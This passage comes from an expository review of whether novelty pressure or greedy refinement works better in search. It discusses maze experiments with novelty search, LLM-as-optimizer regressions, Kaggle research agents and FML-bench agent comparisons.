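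Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such problems to a finger trap, where pulling seems the direct way out but the fingers come free only after pushing them further in. They tested novelty search on small neural networks that steered robots through mazes. Novelty search selected networks for finishing in new places, a second method selected them for finishing close to the exit, and a third selected them at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze.

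| Selection | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

The harder maze has dead ends that lead close to the exit, and following the score there worked no better than chance. On the easier maze, following the score worked every time but took an average of 56,334 evaluations, compared with 18,274 for novelty search.

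Novelty search lost nearly all its advantage over score-following when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the harder maze's outer walls. It solved the opened maze in 5 of 100 runs, and score-following solved it in 2 of 100. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering through the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. The rearranged metaphors and paradoxes in the Carnegie Mellon search without an archive are a bit like those finishing points outside the maze.

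Later work describes the same weakness. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019) warns that in a large space of behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its resources in regions that never lead to a useful solution. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds that features unrelated to the task also hinder the search. But a detailed description of behaviour is not necessarily harmful. Novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly when Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's path as when they recorded only the last.

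They also tried measuring novelty by the score itself, so that two robots counted as different only if they finished at different distances from the exit. This solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite corners could count as the same. A prompt with the two best and two worst strategies similarly covers a wide range of scores, but the strategies may represent very few approaches.

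The maze results may not apply to language models, for two reasons. First, the searches differed in scale. Successful runs of novelty search on the harder maze took about 35,000 evaluations on average, while each of Cheong and colleagues' searches scored 25 training templates. Second, a language model can make larger and better-informed changes than random mutation can. In the example above, a model that understood the setting might jump straight from 2 to 8, so whether a problem is deceptive depends partly on the proposer. In the Carnegie Mellon archive run, the proposer crossed one such gap without novelty pressure by lowering the learning rate of its failed paraphrase template.

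### Fifteen models as refiners

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for narrowing. The researchers ran 15 language models in the same search loop on eight tasks: two travelling-salesman problems, two prompt-writing tasks, two equations to recover from data, and two sets of bin-packing problems. Each model ran twice on each task, and each run had 30 generations of about ten candidates, for a total of roughly 72,000 candidates across all models.

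For each task, all models started from the same population. In each generation, the system drew two or three parents from the top fifth of the pool, favouring higher scores, and showed them to the model with their scores. It then added the new candidates to the pool and discarded the lowest scorers when the pool was full.

A candidate's novelty was its distance from the nearest earlier candidate. For delivery-style tours, this distance was the share of road links the two did not have in common. For equations and packing rules, it was how differently the two candidates behaved on a fixed set of inputs.

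Zhang and colleagues then used regression to see what predicted the final score across 119 model-task pairs. They standardized every quantity, so a coefficient of 0.4 means that a predictor value one standard deviation higher goes with a final score 0.4 standard deviations higher, on average. The table gives the result for each predictor alone, after adjusting for differences between tasks.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Variation explained (%) |
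|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.027 | 0.1 |
| Novelty in the first generation | −0.042 | 0.2 |
| Best score without any search | 0.322 | 10.3 |
| Share of generations that set a new best score | 0.445 | 19.8 |

The best predictor was how often a model set a new record, and it remained strong after adjusting for the model's ability without search. Neither measure of novelty was predictive.

A second regression covered single edits and used the refinement rate, the share of valid candidates that beat the parents in their prompt. Its coefficient of 0.528 was the largest in the study. Models that made larger changes to the parent candidates had worse final scores, but this link disappeared once the regression included the refinement rate. Large changes apparently lowered scores because they produced improvements less often.

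These coefficients probably exaggerate the value of frequent improvement. Every model began a task from the same starting population, and a run's final score is its starting score plus all its gains, so the number of gains is partly a component of the result rather than an independent cause of it. However, this gives no reason to expect novelty to have zero effect, so that finding is harder to dismiss.

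### When novelty went with success

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether novelty depends on how spread out the candidates are. They used an entropy measure that starts from how crowded each candidate's surroundings are:

crowding *gᵢ* = Σⱼ *wⱼ* *K*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

share *qᵢ* = *gᵢ* / Σₖ *gₖ*

entropy = −Σᵢ *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*

The function *K* is 1 for two candidates in the same place and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The result describes only the candidates' positions if every weight *w* is 1, but it describes where the good candidates are if the weights are the candidates' scores.

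Zhang and colleagues interpret low entropy as a concentrated search. If the formula's sums run over the candidates of one generation, as the definition suggests, it only partly supports this interpretation. The following invented cases use four candidates and natural logarithms.

| Positions | Crowding | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All four in the same place | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.39 |
| All four far apart | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
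| Three together and one far away | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.31 |

Entropy is the same when candidates all agree as when they are completely scattered, because every candidate is equally crowded in both cases. Low entropy indicates a cluster with a few outliers, so the entropy results of Zhang and colleagues may reflect that mixture more than narrowness. The researchers also have other evidence of concentration, including maps in which Gemini 1.5 Pro's tours gather into a small region while Mistral 7B's keep drifting.

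Their last regression covered 3,570 generations and predicted the share of candidates that set a new best score. The coefficient was 0.070 for novelty and −0.090 for its interaction with entropy. The effect of novelty is therefore 0.070 − 0.090 × entropy, where entropy is measured in standard deviations from its average. The table shows this effect at three levels of entropy, along with the corresponding effect on the next generation.

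| Entropy | Effect of novelty, same generation | Effect of novelty, next generation |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Average | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.020 | −0.035 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that novelty helps only while the search stays concentrated. The results are slightly more favorable to novelty than that, because its same-generation effect turns negative only when entropy is about 0.8 standard deviations above average. The effects are small, however, and part of the positive effect is automatic, because an exact copy of an earlier candidate has no novelty and can't set a record.

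### Does concentration cause success?

The selection rule makes a model concentrate on a good region once it finds one, because its best candidates become the next parents and their offspring tend to be similar. A model that finds nothing better keeps drawing parents from the scattered starting population. Concentration may therefore be a result of success as well as a cause of it.

Zhang and colleagues mixed models to get closer to a cause. They paired a good refiner with a poor one that had similar ability without search, such as Mistral 24B with Mistral 7B on a 60-city tour, and had the poor refiner write a growing share of each generation. As its share grew, the refinement rate fell. Final scores also fell, steadily on the tour and on bin packing, and less consistently on the task of writing prompts for summaries.

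This is good evidence that it matters which model writes the candidates. But the two models in a pair could differ in many ways besides refinement, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment did not vary novelty or concentration separately. The finding doesn't conflict with Donaghy and Rastogi's results from mixed models, because their models ran separate searches, while here the poor refiner took up places in a shared generation.

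The selection rule further limits the conclusions. Only the top fifth of the pool could supply parents, so a new but low-scoring candidate had almost no chance of becoming one. The maze argument depends on such candidates surviving. The study shows that novelty helps little when the system discards new candidates that don't improve the score immediately, and this would probably be true in a deceptive maze as well.

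The models compared date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. A weak model may produce novel candidates because it can't improve the ones it receives. Asking a strong model for something different produces another kind of novelty, and a comparison between models cannot measure its effect.

Each run had about 300 candidates, and most new records came early. The runs were short compared with the 1,000 steps in Yan and colleagues' experiments, but twelve times as long as the Carnegie Mellon search, so their length is less of an objection when comparing them with that search.

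### Making research agents think alike

A more direct test is to deliberately change the diversity of ideas. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) does this with agents that enter past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent has 24 hours. It begins with up to five ideas, then spends the remaining time debugging and improving them.

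The normal agents were encouraged to produce diverse ideas in three ways. They were shown the ideas so far, told to start with a simple idea and propose more complex ones later, and told to address different aspects of the solution each time. For the comparison, the researchers removed the last two instructions and told the agents to propose ideas similar to the earlier ones listed. The researchers tested two agent designs with DeepSeek R1 on 22 competitions, with ten runs of each.

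The change in the prompt made the ideas more alike. The first ideas used no more than two kinds of model in 70 per cent of competitions, up from 40 per cent. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one design and 8.4 for the other, or roughly 15 and 18 fewer medals out of 220 attempts.

About half of this loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try.

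Diversity here reduced the risk that every attempt would fail. Suppose each approach has an even chance of working. An agent that tries five unrelated approaches will see all of them fail about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), compared with half the time if it tries five versions of one approach that succeed or fail together. The first batch of the Carnegie Mellon archive run was not diverse enough, since the same learning rate ruined two of its five templates.

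The experiment gives stronger evidence that forcing similarity hurts than that adding novelty helps. It had no agent whose prompt was neutral about diversity but otherwise the same, and removing the request for increasing complexity may have caused some of the harm. In a separate test, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all three aids and found that varying the sampling temperature did not change the medal rate. More random sampling did not substitute for different ideas, although it may also have affected the quality of the agents' code.

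In 11,000 runs with six other models, agents with more varied first ideas also tended to win more medals. But the stronger models proposed an average of 3.5 kinds of model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the weaker ones, so general ability could explain both the variety and the medals.

These findings fit Zhang and colleagues' results if variety matters most at the start. Zhang and colleagues gave every search a ready-made population, which may be why novelty in the first generation made no difference, whereas the competition agents had to produce their own starting points.

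### Refining until progress stops

Research agents also provide some evidence on when to switch from refinement to exploration. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, each with three runs of 100 steps. All the agents used the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and testing system, so they differed mainly in how they searched.

The simplest agent, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. Its average improvement was 0.192, on a scale where 1 is usually the full range from the worst to the best possible result. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of alternatives, averaged 0.193.

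Despite the tie, results differed between tasks. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks by how much improvement the agents found for a given amount of code change. They also built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts like Autoresearch and branches out when progress stops.

| Agent | Nine tasks with frequent gains | Nine tasks with rare gains | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (greedy) | 0.349 | 0.035 | 0.192 |
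| AdaptiveSearch | 0.345 | 0.071 | 0.208 |

The greedy agent ranked first of seven on tasks where gains were frequent and sixth where they were rare, as the maze argument predicts. But much of the difference comes from one task, which involves identifying handwritten digits when their colour is a misleading clue. This task accounts for about 60 per cent of the AI Scientist v2's lead over Autoresearch across the nine tasks with rare gains. Zou and colleagues also divided the tasks into these two groups after the runs, using the agents' own results.

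AdaptiveSearch tracks the best score so far. It switches when the average gain over the last 50 steps is at most 0.0005 per step (0.025 in total). If more than 30 steps remain, it starts three branches from the three best programs. Each branch must begin with a different mechanism, not just different settings.

It then distinguishes two kinds of stall. If a branch has barely moved away from the original code, the agent tries deeper changes. If a branch has scattered in many directions, the agent returns to the direction that worked most recently. A stall can therefore be a reason to seek novelty when recent proposals are too alike, or to narrow the search when they are too scattered.

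AdaptiveSearch has a modest overall lead. Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks, and one of its thresholds uses measurements from those runs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also notes, in its own comparison on this benchmark, that the margins between the leading agents are small relative to the variation between repeated runs.

Code diversity alone did not predict success well. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), which used an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, had reported that agents with more varied code did better on several tasks. With 18 tasks, the same measure had a correlation of only 0.09 with the final result, which was not statistically significant. The number of distinct groups of programs had a correlation of 0.01.

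The larger study did find that successful runs tended to move farther from the original code and in fewer directions, but these correlations were also weak (0.12 for distance and −0.14 for the number of directions). Neither was significant within either group of nine tasks, so they may partly reflect differences between the groups.

### Conditions and measurable signs

The conditions in this part are inferences from the evidence, since no experiment has varied them all in an archive search. A simple calculation shows what they have in common. Suppose a refinement succeeds with probability *q* and then gains *g* points, while a novel proposal opens up a better approach with probability *p* and eventually gains *G* points. Per proposal, novelty is the better choice when

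*p* × *G* > *q* × *g*

If a novel proposal has a 1 per cent chance of gaining 10 points, its average gain is 0.10 points. Refinements that succeed 30 per cent of the time and gain half a point average 0.15, so they are the better choice. When their success rate drops to 10 per cent, their average falls to 0.05, and novelty becomes the better choice.

The budget matters because rare successes need many attempts. If each novel proposal has a 1 per cent chance of success, 25 proposals have a 22 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. A new approach also needs further evaluations to refine it before it can overtake the old one.

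A system can estimate *q* and *g* from its recent proposals, but nobody knows *p* or *G* in advance. The table applies this reasoning to conditions a designer can check, with values from the Carnegie Mellon archive run.

| Condition | Case for novelty pressure | What to measure | Carnegie Mellon archive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have stalled | Stronger | Gain in the best score over recent rounds, compared with the noise | No gain in validation accuracy after round 2 |
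| The retained context has stopped changing | Stronger | Entries in the prompt that are new since the last round | Two of four in round 1, then none |
| The seeds are few or human-made | Stronger | Number of distinct, workable approaches among them | Two: rewriting and listing implications |
| The budget is long | Stronger | Evaluations left when refinement stalls | Ten templates after round 2 |
| The proposer trains on its winners | Stronger | Repeats among proposals from one prompt, before and after training | One exact copy in the last batch of five |
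| Small improvements keep coming | Weaker | Share of proposals that beat the best strategies in the prompt | None of 25 |
| Evaluations are scarce | Weaker | Cost of testing one strategy | 150 self-edits |

Most of these signs supported using novelty pressure in that run, but the small budget was a reason against it. The refinement figure depends on the imported scores, so the human templates should be retested before anyone concludes that refinement had failed.

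A single warning sign can mislead. El and colleagues used an unchanging prompt with seven varied designs, and it did well, so a frozen prompt is more worrying when it holds few approaches and the proposals have begun to repeat. Likewise, human-made seeds are a problem mainly when there are few of them, or when they score so high that nothing new can replace them.

Novelty pressure plausibly helps when the proposer is trained, but the evidence is indirect and comes largely from ThetaEvolve's better results with a varied database. Sampling a hundred templates from the same prompt before and after each round of training would show whether the proposer has begun to repeat itself, without fine-tuning test copies.

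Noise makes it hard to recognize a stall. A rule like AdaptiveSearch's needs 50 steps of history, but Cheong and colleagues' whole search covered only 25 templates. In a search that short, a better sign of a stall would be that no proposal beat the strategies in its prompt by more than the difference between two tests of the same template.

Michailidis and colleagues' results suggest that the gains from novelty may be rare and large. If so, an experiment with only a few runs could easily miss them or greatly overstate them.

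Scarce evaluations are a reason to keep exploration short, but starting with varied strategies can still help. Audran-Reiss and colleagues' agents benefited from varied first ideas even though each had only a day. A search with 25 templates in batches of five might sensibly vary the whole first batch, then refine whatever works while reserving one template in each later batch for a different approach. That would use nine templates for variety and leave sixteen for refinement.
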